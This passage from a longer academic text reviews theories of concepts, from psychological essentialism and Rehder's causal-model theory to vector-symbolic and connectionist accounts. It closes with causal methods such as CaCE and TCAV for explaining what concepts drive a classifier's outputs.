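The older children in Keil's experiments were sure that the raccoon was still a raccoon, but they could hardly have said what made it one. In 1989, Medin and the psychologist Andrew Ortony proposed that people often think this way. They called their account psychological essentialism: people believe that the members of a natural kind share a hidden essence, which makes them members and causes the features we see. Medin and Rips, in *Concepts and Categories*, describe this belief as an "IOU for a theory", because people think that something must serve as the essence but leave the task of finding out what it is to others or to a later time.

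The theory is only about what people believe. Medin and Rips note that biologists and philosophers of science don't think essences can explain the properties of real species, although chemical kinds such as gold may come closer to having them. People probably don't believe that every category has an essence. For example, nothing inside a dog makes it a pet, though something inside it may make it a dog.

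Belief in an unknown essence could still be useful. If one hidden cause produces the features of tigers, then tigers probably share many features that nobody has discovered yet, and studying a few tigers is a sensible way to learn about the rest. The belief would explain why the children Gelman and Markman tested extended a fact about one fish to another that looked quite different. It would also explain why children in their first years of school think a piglet raised by cows will grow up to be a pig.

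Essentialism also makes the shallowness of everyday theories less of a problem, because people can use an essence in their reasoning without knowing what it is. It only partly answers Laurence and Margolis, who pointed out that most people's theories of dogs and bears are the same except for the name. An essentialist can say that "dog" refers to whatever has the same hidden nature as the animals we call dogs. But then the animals' actual hidden nature determines what the word refers to, and people's theory adds little more than the belief that this nature exists.

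### Whether people really rely on essences

Much of the evidence for essentialism in adults comes from Rips's stories about animals that change. In one type of story, a birdlike creature turns into something like an insect after contact with toxic waste, but later has birdlike offspring. People rated the changed creature as more typical of an insect but more likely to be a bird. An essentialist would expect this, because the offspring show that the creature has kept its inherited nature.

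The psychologist James Hampton and two colleagues noticed that the average rating for what the creature was fell near the middle of the scale, and suspected that this was because people disagreed. They gave 16 stories of this kind to 32 students, with a scale from 1, for the original kind, to 10, for the new one. After an accidental change, the average was 8.5 for typicality and 4.8 for what the creature was. But few students thought the creature was halfway between the two kinds. Twelve consistently said that it had become the new kind of animal, and the other 20 said that it had not.

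Hampton's group then asked one set of people about typicality and another about kind, so that nobody would feel they had to answer the two questions differently. The gap between the two ratings disappeared, and only 8 of the 32 people who judged the creature's kind answered as an essentialist of any sort would. In a third experiment, 37 of 46 people went by looks and behaviour even though the stories mentioned the offspring, compared with 46 of 47 when the stories left the offspring out.

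This is strong evidence against the idea that most people classify animals by a fixed inner essence, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they use causal knowledge. In the first experiment, ten of the twelve people who said that the creature had changed kind mentioned its offspring or the cause of the change at least some of the time. Hampton's group suggest that these people took a complete change in looks and behaviour as a sign that the causes inside the animal had changed too. On that view, an animal's kind depends on a network of causes, and a thorough enough change to that network changes its kind.

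Barbara Malt (1994) tested whether people treat H2O as the essence of water by asking them to estimate how much H2O various liquids contain. If H2O determined what counts as water, the liquids people call water should contain more of it than the liquids they don't. But people estimated that tea is around 90% H2O and swamp water around 70%, and they call only the swamp water "water". Malt found that a liquid's source and use also affected whether people called it water. An essentialist could reply that people regard swamp water as water with dirt in it, and that they have a separate word for tea because they drink it for its taste. On this view, people can still believe that water has an essence, but the essence doesn't determine how they use the word, so the belief explains less.

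The philosopher Michael Strevens (2000) thinks the evidence can be explained without assuming that people believe in essences. People may believe that tigers have stripes because of one causal law about tigers and claws because of another, without believing that a single thing causes both. On this account, a child who says that the altered raccoon is still a raccoon believes that dyeing fur doesn't affect the causes that matter, and need not believe in a raccoon essence. Most of the experiments fit either account, since on both, people expect kinds to have stable, hidden causes.

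Woo-kyoung Ahn and several other psychologists, including Gelman and Medin, replied in 2001 that essences are still needed. Medin and Rips single out one experiment cited in that reply, in which Lee Brooks and a colleague taught people artificial categories whose members had no single feature in common. People who learned the categories still believed that each had a defining property. This suggests that people expect a common property even where there is none, but they could expect one without thinking that it causes the others, as an essence would. Medin and Rips themselves disagree, with Medin finding Strevens's account too loose and Rips finding essentialism too restrictive.

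Strevens's account is the more economical one, because it explains most of the same results and assumes less about what people believe. Both sides accept that people think hidden causes produce the features of a natural kind, and the knowledge-based view doesn't depend on any further belief.

### Why a cause counts for more than its effect

If people think of a category in terms of causes, some features should matter more than others because of their causal role. Ahn and colleagues tested this with invented animals called roobans, which eat fruit, have sticky feet and build nests in trees. People learned that eating fruit tends to make roobans' feet sticky and that sticky feet tend to let them build their nests. They then judged how likely an animal was to be a rooban if it lacked one of the three features.

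People thought an animal that didn't eat fruit was the least likely to be a rooban, followed by one without sticky feet. They were most willing to accept an animal that lacked only the nest. Psychologists call this the causal status effect. Other things being equal, a feature counts for more the earlier it comes in a causal chain. But features often also differ in how noticeable they are and how well they distinguish one category from another.

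The effect also appears outside the laboratory. According to Medin and Rips, the manual that American clinicians use to diagnose mental disorders defines the disorders by rules and avoids theories about their causes. Clinicians still give more weight to symptoms they believe cause other symptoms.

An essentialist can explain the effect by saying that early causes are closer to the essence and so are better evidence of it. But perhaps people ask whether the category would produce the whole combination of features, rather than ranking the features one by one.

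### How likely a category is to produce an object

In *Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets*, the psychologist Bob Rehder develops this second idea into a formal theory he calls causal-model theory. According to this theory, people represent a category as a causal model, and they judge an object to be a good member to the extent that the model would be likely to generate its features.

The theory describes a cause and one effect with three probabilities. The first is the probability that a member of the category has the cause. The second, the strength of the link, is the probability that the cause, when present, brings about the effect. The third, the background rate, is the probability that something else brings about the effect.

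In an example with invented numbers, birds' wings cause flight. The probability of wings is 0.8, the strength of the causal link is 0.7 and the background rate of flight is 0.2. A bird with wings fails to fly only if neither the wings nor anything else causes flight. The probability of that is (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.24, so a bird with wings flies with probability 0.76. A bird without wings flies with probability 0.2, the background rate.

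Multiplying the probabilities along the arrow gives the likelihood of each combination. The last column shows the likelihoods if wings and flight were independent but just as common overall, at 0.8 and 0.648.

| Features | Calculation | Likelihood with the causal link | Likelihood without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings and flight | 0.8 × 0.76 | 0.608 | 0.518 |
| Wings only | 0.8 × 0.24 | 0.192 | 0.282 |
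| Flight only | 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.130 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.070 |

An animal that has no wings and doesn't fly fits the category four times as well as one that flies without wings, even though it has fewer of the features that birds usually have. A bird without wings is unusual, but once the wings are missing we expect it not to fly. A bird that flies without wings is more unusual, because it also needs some other cause of flight. Without the causal link between wings and flight, the order reverses and the animal that flies fits better. It is an open question whether a score along a single concept vector could reproduce the causal ordering.

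The same table produces Ahn's causal status effect. For a bird with both features, removing flight cuts the likelihood from 0.608 to 0.192, about a third of its original value. Removing wings cuts it to 0.040, about a fifteenth. Wings, the cause, count for more than flight even though nobody gave them a larger weight.

Something can fit a category well and still probably not belong to it. Most things without wings that can't fly aren't birds. In Rehder's theory, people choose between categories by comparing how likely each one is to produce the object. Suppose that 5% of other animals have wings and 5% fly, independently of each other. The probability that one of these animals has neither feature is then 0.9025, and the probability that it flies without wings is 0.0475. If birds and other animals are the only options, the evidence that an animal with neither feature is a bird is 0.16/(0.16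 + 0.9025), or about 0.15. For an animal that flies without wings, it is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0475), or about 0.46. The animal that flies without wings fits the bird category less well, but it is more likely to be a bird. The ordering in the table applies when people judge how well something fits a single category, which is what Rehder's experiments asked them to do.

### Judging shrimp by their causes

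Rehder tested the theory on 108 students. Each student learned about one of six invented categories, all of which had four features. Lake Victoria Shrimp, for example, had a large amount of a certain neurotransmitter and a long-lasting flight response, among other features. One third read that the first feature causes each of the other three, another third read that the first three features each cause the fourth, and the rest read nothing about causes. The students had to pass a test on this material without a mistake before rating all 16 possible combinations of features from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted the category.

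Students who had learned that three features cause the fourth gave an average rating of 26.3 to an animal with only the effect and 70.0 to an animal with none of the four features. Students who knew nothing about causes rated the same two animals 67.0 and 70.7. Students who had learned that one feature causes the other three gave 39.4 to an animal with all three effects but not their cause, and 60.0 to an animal with none of the features. Both groups that had learned about causes rated an animal with no typical features higher than one whose features conflicted with the causes they had learned. Knowledge of causes also raised the ratings of animals with all four features, from 75.6 to about 91.

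A defender of similarity could again treat relations as extra attributes, and give each animal credit for every cause and effect that are both present or both absent. This explains many of the ratings, but it treats each causal link separately and ignores its direction. When three features can each cause the fourth, one of them is enough to explain why the fourth is present. Causal-model theory therefore predicts, as counting matching pairs does not, that the first cause will raise the rating more than the second or third. Adding one cause to an animal with only the effect raised its rating from 26.3 to between 56 and 58, more than doubling it. A second cause raised it to between 71 and 76, and a third to 91.0, each an increase of less than a third.

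The theory also predicts that effects of the same cause tend to occur together, while independent causes of the same effect do not. The students' ratings followed both predictions. All the material was verbal, so researchers could ask a language model the same questions.

The high rating for an animal with no features may have had nothing to do with causes, though. The students hadn't learned how common each feature was, and animals without a feature had a "normal" value instead, such as a normal flight response. Perhaps students thought that an animal went together well just because it was normal in every way.

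### Single causes and whole patterns

Jessecae Marsh and Ahn raised this objection in 2006 against a later study of Rehder's. They argued that the word "normal" had made people care too much about whether the features fitted together (the coherence effect) and had hidden the greater weight people gave to causes. When they replaced "normal" with an opposite, such as "low density" as the opposite of "high density", and told people which features were typical, people gave more weight to early causes and less to coherence.

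Rehder and Kim (2008), in *The Role of Coherence in Causal-Based Categorization*, point out that Marsh and Ahn changed two things at once. Rehder and Kim therefore told all 72 of their students that most members of a category have each typical feature, and varied only the word for the alternative. One category was an invented type of star, the Myastar. Its ionised helium makes it hot, which in turn leads to a high density and a large number of planets. Half the students read that some Myastars have a normal density, and the other half read that some have a low density.

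The results were the opposite of what Marsh and Ahn had predicted. With "normal", the first cause in the chain counted for more than the other three features, which counted equally. With opposites, all four features counted about equally, and the coherence effect was more than twice as large. So the word "normal" can't explain why people care whether an object's features make sense together. The causal status effect can also disappear after a small change of wording, so it is a poor basis for a general account of concepts.

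*Causal status and coherence in causal-based categorization* (2010) reports that stronger causal links made the causal status effect weaker, which helps explain why the effect is inconsistent. Rehder's theory can explain this finding, but the view that causes matter because other features depend on them can't easily do so, since a stronger link means more dependence. In the example of wings and flight, raising the strength of the link from 0.7 to 0.95 lowers the likelihood of wings without flight to 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.032, which is below the 0.040 for flight without wings. Wings now lead to flight so reliably that a bird with wings that can't fly is stranger than one that flies without wings.

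### When examples don't show the causal pattern

The knowledge in these experiments comes from what people read, but people also learn about categories from examples. Rehder (1999), in *A Causal-Model Theory of Categorization*, analyses experiments run with the psychologist Reid Hastie in which students had both sources of information. In one experiment, 216 students learned about an invented category, and most of them read about causal links between its features. All of them then practised on examples that didn't support those links, because having one feature didn't make another any more likely.

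Rehder then compared how closely three models matched the students' ratings. For students who had learned that three features cause a fourth, the typical error on a 100-point scale was 9.0 points for a prototype model, 6.7 for an exemplar model and 1.8 for the causal model. All three models had four adjustable numbers, so greater flexibility doesn't explain the causal model's closer fit. For students who had read nothing about causes, the exemplar model fit almost as well as the causal one, with an error of 2.9 points compared with 2.5.

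The students had learned the causal links only minutes earlier, from sentences describing each mechanism, so they may have relied on those links more than they would on half-remembered beliefs about real animals. Even so, two students who had practised on the same examples could disagree about which new examples belonged to the category, because they had read different explanations of how the features were connected.

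## The case that concepts are vectors

Rehder's causal models describe what people know about a category, but not the format in which the mind stores it. The link from wings to flight might be stored as a sentence in some inner language, a diagram, or a pattern of activity across many neurons. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), argue that human concepts are vectors. On their view, "accordion", "seven" and "items you'd take from your home in a fire" are each a point in a space with perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions.

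They argue that vectors can do everything that each major theory of concepts requires, including storing naive theories. They don't offer this as a rival to the knowledge-based view. If they are right, a vector could hold explanatory knowledge, and a network's use of vectors would not be evidence that it lacks such knowledge.

### No meaning in isolation

The idea goes back to the psychologist Roger Shepard, who developed a technique called multidimensional scaling. It takes people's judgments of how similar things are and places those things on a map so that the distances between them match the judgments. Applied to judgments about pairs of colours, the technique recovers the colour wheel, even though it doesn't assume that colours form a circle.

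A point on such a map stands for red because of its position relative to the other colours, not because of its coordinates. Suppose red is at (3, 4). Rotating the whole map a quarter turn moves red to (−4, 3) and changes the coordinates of every other colour too, but all the distances stay the same, so the new map fits the judgments equally well.

Piantadosi and colleagues apply this to concepts in general. A vector gets its meaning from its distances and angles to other vectors and from the computations that use it. Analogies show how relations between vectors can represent information. To complete "car is to cars as apple is to what?", one can subtract the vector for "car" from the vector for "cars" and add the difference to the vector for "apple". In some models of word meaning, the sum is close to the vector for "apples". The difference between "car" and "cars" stands for the plural only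 because many other pairs of words differ in about the same way. The method has known flaws, and other geometric comparisons match human analogies better, but Piantadosi and colleagues' argument requires only that geometry can represent relations.

### Fractions as pairs of integers

Distances alone won't give a vector the meaning of "cause" or "seven". For this, Piantadosi and colleagues turn to Church encoding, named after the logician Alonzo Church, which means using the workings of one system to reproduce those of another. Their example is a computer that can handle only whole numbers. A programmer can still make it work with fractions by storing a/b as the pair (a, b) and writing two rules:

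- (a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)
- (a, b) × (c, d) = (ac, bd)

To add a half and a third, the computer applies the first rule to (1, 2) and (1, 3) and gets (1 × 3 + 1 × 2, 2 × 3), or (5, 6). This pair represents five sixths, which is the right answer, although the computer has only added and multiplied whole numbers.

The pair (1, 2) stands for a half in the first program because of what the rules do with it, and nothing in the pair makes the 1 a numerator. Another program might store positions on a grid and add pairs entry by entry. In that program, (1, 2) + (1, 3) is (2, 5), and (1, 2) means one step east and two steps north.

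Philosophers call this kind of meaning conceptual role, the idea behind Carey's claim that concepts get their identity from their roles in theories. Piantadosi and colleagues think that many human concepts work this way. We understand "postage stamp", for example, through its relations to letters, delivery and payment. This view faces the problem of holism, because a new belief about the post could change the role of "stamp" and so its meaning. It also has to explain how internal roles connect to actual stamps. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that networks trained on both pictures and text show one way to do this.

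Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, make the same argument about the networks behind chatbots. They say these networks probably capture important aspects of meaning, because meaning can come from the relations between a system's internal states. They conclude that we can determine what a network means only by examining these relations, not by looking at its architecture.

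### Storing facts by multiplication

Piantadosi and colleagues argue that vectors, or lists of numbers, can represent structured thoughts. Critics of neural networks long denied this. A structured representation must distinguish lightning causing a fire from a fire causing lightning, even though both involve the same three concepts. The argument relies on vector symbolic architectures, a family of methods for doing symbolic computation with vectors. These methods give each symbol a vector, often a random one, and combine the vectors into facts with simple arithmetic.

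Their example is a record of where American presidents were born. The version below uses invented vectors of eight entries, each 1 or −1.

| Symbol | Vector |
|---|---|
| Virginia | (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Texas | (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Washington | (−1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Johnson | (1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1) |

To record that George Washington was born in Virginia, we bind the two vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry (written ⊙). The result is (−1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1). Binding Texas to Lyndon Johnson gives (1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1). Adding the two results stores both facts in one vector, y = (0, 0, 0, −2, 0, 2, −2, 2).

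To find where Johnson was born, we divide y by Johnson's vector. Dividing by 1 or −1 is the same as multiplying by it, so the result is y ⊙ Johnson = (0, 0, 0, 2, 0, −2, 2, −2). The fact about Washington is still mixed into this vector, so we compare it with each known symbol by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The total is 8 for Texas and 0 for Virginia, Washington and Johnson, so the answer is Texas.

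The totals come out cleanly because the four vectors are orthogonal, meaning that comparing any two of them this way gives a total of 0. Long vectors chosen at random work nearly as well. Comparing two random vectors of 10,000 entries typically gives a total about 100 above or below 0, while comparing a vector with itself gives 10,000. If we stored 100 facts in one such vector and looked up one of them, the other 99 would add noise of about 1,000, but the right answer would still stand out at around 10,000.

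The same arithmetic could store a causal graph, with one change. Since a ⊙ b equals b ⊙ a, multiplying "wings" by "flight" doesn't record which causes which. Piantadosi and colleagues mention that reversibly shuffling a vector's entries solves this. For example, before multiplying, we could shift each entry of the effect's vector one place to the right and move the last entry to the front.

Let "wings" be (1, 1, −1, −1) and "flight" be (1, −1, 1, 1). Shifting "flight" gives (1, 1, −1, 1), and multiplying this by "wings" gives (1, 1, 1, −1), which stores "wings cause flight". The reverse claim, "flight causes wings", gives (−1, −1, 1, −1), so the encoding now preserves the direction of causation. To find what wings cause, we multiply the stored vector by "wings" and shift the result back, which returns (1, −1, 1, 1), the vector for "flight".

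A graph with several arrows is the sum of several such vectors, and multiplying each arrow's vector by the strength of its link, such as 0.7, before adding it would record that strength. So a single long vector could hold all of Rehder's model of a category. But working out how likely a bird with wings is to fly also requires a process that retrieves the link's strength and the background rate from the vector and applies the rule for combining them.

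### One format for every theory of concepts

Piantadosi and colleagues argue that vectors can reproduce the main findings behind each theory of concepts. Prototypes are the easy case, because the vector for "bird" can be closer to the vector for "robin" than to the vector for "penguin". Definitions are harder. Piantadosi and colleagues treat a definition as something people or language models can produce from the vector when asked, whereas the classical view holds that a concept consists of its definition.

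On this view, many tasks use a single store of concept vectors. One function applied to the "dog" vector gives similarity judgments, another gives features, and another a definition. Learning adjusts the vectors until they serve all the tasks at once. This would explain why no single experiment seems to reveal what a concept is, since each would measure the output of only one function.

Piantadosi and colleagues discuss the theory-theory only briefly. Whether a group of people counts as a parade depends on how many there are, why they are there and how they are walking, and people understand "electron" through its relations to "charge" and "nucleus". In cases like these, meaning comes largely from relations between symbols, which Church encoding captures. They add that psychologists have already formalised naive theories as logical laws, such as the law that two positive poles don't attract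 each other, and as Bayesian networks, the type of graph that Rehder uses. They say vectors can hold both. They also cite Piantadosi and Hill's argument that language models acquire something like a theory's network of terms.

This shows that vectors could store a naive theory, but not that human brains or trained networks store theories this way. The ability to encode a theory is also not special to vectors, because many very simple systems can imitate any computation, including grids of cells that switch on and off by local rules. Piantadosi and colleagues agree, and prefer vectors mainly because vectors handle degrees of similarity and look more like the activity of neurons. They leave open what evidence could distinguish vector models from the alternatives.

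### The limits they admit

Current language models are better at causal reasoning, combining concepts and analogy than Piantadosi and colleagues suggested in 2024, when they wrote that even the most advanced models struggled with all three. Their source on causal reasoning tested GPT-3, a 2020 model that current ones far surpass. Their doubts about biology have held up better. Nobody knows whether an entry in a concept vector would correspond to a synapse, a neuron or a brain region, and language models learn from far more words than any child hears.

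The theory also has an internal problem. Binding works best when the vectors are unrelated, but similarity requires related things to have similar vectors. Suppose "robin" and "canary" are long vectors that agree on 90% of their entries, as we might want for two small songbirds. If we bind "red breast" to "robin" and "yellow" to "canary" and add the results, querying the sum for the robin's colour returns "red breast" at full strength and "yellow" at 80%. Random vectors would keep the two birds' colours apart, but then "robin" would be no more similar to "canary" than to an unrelated concept. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that each task might use its own transformed copy of the vectors, but leave the details to future work.

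Some evidence suggests that networks trained to predict language develop something like binding, but Piantadosi and colleagues leave open how these networks come to encode conceptual roles, "if they do at all".

### Effects of a theory in a network without one

When facts about one bird leak into those about another, a record of birth places or colours becomes unreliable, but the same leakage lets a network infer facts that were not in its training data. Researchers in the older connectionist tradition, which explains thinking by the flow of activation among many simple units, used this to challenge the theory-theory directly. In *Semantic Cognition*, the connectionists Rogers and McClelland (2003) argue that a simple trained network can produce several of the effects that psychologists had credited to naive theories.

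Their model has input units for things, such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and for four relations: "is a", "is", "can" and "has". Given "canary" and "can", the network should switch on the output units for growing, moving, flying and singing. Each thing first activates a layer of units that holds its vector, and a second layer combines this vector with the relation before the network produces its output. Training compares each output with the correct one and slightly adjusts the connection weights to reduce the error. Nobody builds in a theory of living things or specifies which properties matter.

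At first, the weights are small and random, and all the items have nearly the same vector. With training, plants separate from animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual kinds from one another. Plants and animals separate first because they differ in many properties. Animals move and have skin, while plants have roots, so any weight change that separates the two groups reduces many errors at once. Rogers and McClelland call the tendency of a set of properties to occur together coherent covariation.

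One of Rogers and McClelland's simulations bears on the argument that similarity can't determine how much weight each property gets. In the simulation, size distinguished trees from flowers but not birds from fish, and brightness did the reverse. When the trained network processed new things, it grouped the plants by size and the animals by brightness. So the same property mattered a lot in one domain and little in another, as blackness does for coal and tyres. Murphy and Medin credited such differences to naive theories, but the network learned them from the statistics of its examples.

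The network can also change how it generalises, as Carey saw children do between the ages of four and ten. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each thing has a vector of two entries, and the network's output is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by its own weight. The robin's vector is (1, 0), and training the network that a robin has some new organ sets the weights to (1, 0). Early in training, the salmon's vector is (0.9, 0.4), so the network also attributes the organ to the salmon, with a strength of 0.9. Later, the salmon's vector is (0, 1) and the canary's is (0.8, 0.6). The same training about the robin now gives the canary a strength of 0.8 and the salmon 0. The network has started to treat the organ as something birds have, without being taught a rule about birds.

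In a later summary of the book, *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (2008), Rogers and McClelland apply the model to findings that had turned psychologists away from similarity, including the coherence of some categories, the importance of different properties for different concepts, and the way children's concepts reorganise. The model strengthens Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors's claim that covariation explains coherence. It also suggests why people overlook most correlations, since such a network learns a correlation quickly if it belongs to a large cluster and slowly if it is isolated.

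### The answer from defenders of theories

Someone still had to choose the model's inputs and outputs. Rogers and McClelland's network has an output for flying but none for weighing less than 1,000 kilograms, a property that plums share with lawnmowers. They can reply that perception and language make a similar selection for children, and that a property everything shares wouldn't help to tell things apart. But the four relations also divide up the network's knowledge in advance, and a defender of theory-based concepts can ask where a child gets that division.

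Researchers who study analogy made a different criticism of Rogers and McClelland's network. In their view, people represent relations explicitly, as structures with slots that different things can fill, and analogies between these structures predict how quickly and how broadly children's concepts change with experience. They argued that the network fails to reproduce these changes because it handles relations badly. It treats "can" as another input, and it cannot represent that one thing causes another while keeping track of which is the cause. Vector binding can represent this, so the criticism applies to this network but not to vectors in general.

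The experiments on causal explanations raise a further difficulty. Lin and Murphy's two groups disagreed about which tools were tuks because they had read different things about the loop. A network that learns only from the pictures would treat the loop the same way in both cases. To reproduce the disagreement, it would also have to learn from the text and connect "slips over an animal's head" with what happens if the loop is missing. A connectionist can say that this connection comes from earlier experience with loops and ropes. That may be right, but such knowledge is close to what Murphy and Medin meant by a theory.

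*Using domain-general principles to explain children's causal reasoning abilities* (McClelland and Thompson, 2007) extends the connectionist approach to causation. Its network groups objects by what they make happen and can draw several kinds of causal inference that four-year-olds draw, without any mechanism specific to causation. This counts against the idea that children need an inborn principle of causation. It is weaker evidence against naive theories, because a network that has learned which objects make things happen has learned something causal, even if its learning method is general.

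Rogers and McClelland make a good case that learned covariation alone can explain some of the evidence for naive theories, such as the finding that some properties matter more than others. Their case is weaker for Rehder's findings, which depended on what people had read about causes.

### Encoding a concept and explaining it

All of this supports the claim that vectors can encode concepts, perhaps including their causal structure. It doesn't follow that a single vector, shown without the computation that uses it, explains a concept.

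The vector (1, 1, 1, −1) stored the claim that wings cause flight. Suppose "virus" had been (1, 1, 1, 1) and "runny nose" had been (1, 1, −1, 1). Shifting "runny nose" one place and multiplying it by "virus" also gives (1, 1, 1, −1), so the same vector would store the claim that a virus causes a runny nose. For any vector we pick for the cause, exactly one vector for the effect gives this result, and the same is true of longer vectors. To know what the stored vector means, we need the vectors for the other symbols and the procedure for reading it.

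Piantadosi and colleagues make only the first claim. Their account of meaning rules out the second, because they hold that nobody can determine what a vector means in isolation. Piantadosi and Hill take the same position on language models. Rogers and McClelland also make only the first claim. In their network, the canary's vector alone doesn't show that canaries can fly. The network produces that answer only when the relation "can" is switched on and the later weights are applied, so most of the network's information about canaries is outside the canary's vector.

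Murphy and Medin make neither claim. They describe what a concept contains and how people use it, and their account is consistent with a vector holding all of it.

Kim and colleagues come closest to the second claim, because they present a concept activation vector as the network's counterpart of a concept that people can name. Their TCAV score does depend on more than the vector, since the gradient for "zebra" depends on every layer after the one where they found the vector for stripes. But the score records only whether a small step towards stripes raises or lowers the "zebra" output. It leaves out any causal links the network has learned between stripes and a zebra's other features.

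## The case for measuring what a concept causes a model to do

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) argue that an explanation should report how a network's output changes when a concept changes. They use the example of a network that recognises bicycles, which often appear in street photographs with cars. If editing the cars out of the pictures hardly changes the network's output, cars don't explain why it labels a picture "bicycle".

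On this view, an analyst can measure a concept's effect by changing the concept and comparing the network's outputs before and after, without knowing what the concept is made of or where the network stores it.

### The average effect and the effect on one input

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect, or CaCE, of a concept C on a network's output f as

CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

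In the street example, f is the probability that the network gives to "bicycle", and C is 1 if the picture contains a car and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over pictures. do(C = 1) means putting a car in the picture, and do(C = 0) means taking it out. If the result is 0, cars make no difference on average. The largest possible effect is 1.

The average depends on where the pictures come from. In Goyal and colleagues' causal graph, concepts such as objects, backgrounds and lighting cause the picture, and the picture causes the output. Anyone with the network can run the second step exactly, but the first step is the process by which the world produces street photographs, which nobody can write down in full. The definition of CaCE includes this process, so the same network can have a different CaCE if a different process produces its pictures.

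An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If adding a car raised the output by 0.3 in half the pictures and lowered it by 0.3 in the rest, the CaCE would be 0. For a single input x, one can instead compare the output with the output for x′, a counterfactual version of the same input in which only the concept is different:

ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x)

The extra letter stands for "individual". In one of Goyal and colleagues' examples, a network trained to tell women from men gave a face with glasses a 0.88 probability of being a woman. It gave a generated version of the same face without glasses a probability of 0.40, so the glasses raised the output by 0.48. In that network's training pictures, 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For a network trained with a milder bias of 60% and 40%, removing the glasses from another face changed the output by only 0.02.

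### Red bars and green bars

To compare CaCE, their causal measure, with TCAV, Goyal and colleagues used simple pictures drawn by a program. Each picture has one red or green bar, either horizontal or vertical, and the network has to identify the bar's orientation. Because the program can redraw any bar in the other colour and change nothing else, the researchers could calculate the CaCE of colour exactly.

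When both colours were equally common in both classes (horizontal and vertical bars), the network ignored colour. The CaCE was zero, and TCAV also gave colour no importance. Goyal and colleagues then made 90% of the horizontal bars red, but 10% of the vertical ones. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour and gave the same answer when they recoloured a bar. The CaCE was zero again, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible.

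A correlation in the data can mislead a method that only observes. Suppose there are equally many vertical and horizontal bars, and that 90% of the green bars and 10% of the red ones are vertical. If the network outputs 1 for every vertical bar and 0 for every horizontal one, its average output is 0.9 for green bars and 0.1 for red ones. Without the do-operators, the formula gives the difference, 0.8, as the effect of colour, even though the network doesn't use colour. With a weaker bias of 60% and 40%, the same arithmetic gives 0.2. Goyal and colleagues measured 0.21 in that case, while the true effect was 0.00.

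TCAV doesn't calculate this difference, and Goyal and colleagues say only that the correlation "probably" distorted its score. The way the score works suggests two possible reasons. If the green examples came from the biased set, most of them were vertical, and the direction learned for "green" would point partly towards "vertical". The score also depends only on signs, so even a negligible dependence on colour could make it high.

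In a more extreme version, 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, and this time the network did use colour. The CaCE rose to 0.58, while the TCAV score stayed at 1.0. The two numbers needn't be equal, but TCAV gave the same score to a network that used colour and one that didn't, which is a serious failure for a measure of whether a concept matters.

### Ways to estimate the effect

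Outside such experiments, researchers can't redraw the world with one concept changed, so they have to approximate the change. For pictures, Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that here generates a picture from random numbers, a class label and a concept label. Changing only the concept label gave them two pictures that should differ only in the concept. The average difference in the classifier's output across such pairs estimates the CaCE. For the bars with the 99% bias, the estimate was 0.59, close to the true value of 0.58.

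A second version starts from a real picture, works out which random numbers could have produced it, and redraws it with the concept flipped. This allows estimates for single pictures, but it was less accurate, giving 0.30 for the same bars.

The autoencoder learns from biased pictures too, so it might add cars whenever someone asks it for bicycles. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. The class label should have a large effect, and a random label should have none. On coloured digits, the class label's effect was 0.152, against a limit of about 0.2, and the random label's was 0.003. They warn that passing these checks doesn't prove an estimate right, although failing them suggests it is badly wrong. Image generators have since improved. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a generator with a built-in layer of named concepts that a user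 can switch on and off.

For text, a language model can do the editing. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompt one to change a single concept in a restaurant review, such as the service. Drawing on a causal graph, the prompt tells the language model to hold fixed any confounders (concepts that influence both the service and the text). It can also mention mediators (concepts that the service influences) and let them change. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) warns that unconstrained edits often drift away from natural data, and takes its comparison cases from real datasets instead.

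Matching compares existing texts instead of generating new ones. To estimate how friendly service affects a review's predicted rating, the analyst finds a similar review that praises the service and compares the model's outputs for the two. Gat and colleagues found this up to 1,000 times faster than generating text. The accuracy of matching depends on the reviews available. When they added human-written counterfactuals to the pool, the average error of their best matching method fell from 0.52 to 0.09.

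Concept erasure changes the network's activations, not the input. The analyst finds the directions that a linear classifier uses to detect the concept, removes them from the activation and runs the rest of the network. The change in the output is the concept's estimated effect. For example, if the activation is (2, 1) and the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8), the activation's component along that direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along the direction is 0. Because erasure uses the concept vector to intervene, any fault in the vector carries over to the estimate. If the direction for stripes also represents dry grass, erasing it removes both. Erasure also can't change a concept from one value to another, such as an applicant's gender from male to female.

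Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, build the intervention into the network. Their emotion recogniser has a middle layer with one number for each small movement of the face, so setting a number to zero removes that movement. They train it so that removing a movement changes a prediction only if a causal graph they supply links the two. On videos of people in pain, the agreement between the movements the network used and a standard pain formula rose from 0.08 to 0.57, while detection became slightly less accurate. They point out that this shows the network follows the graph, not that it discovered it.

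### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

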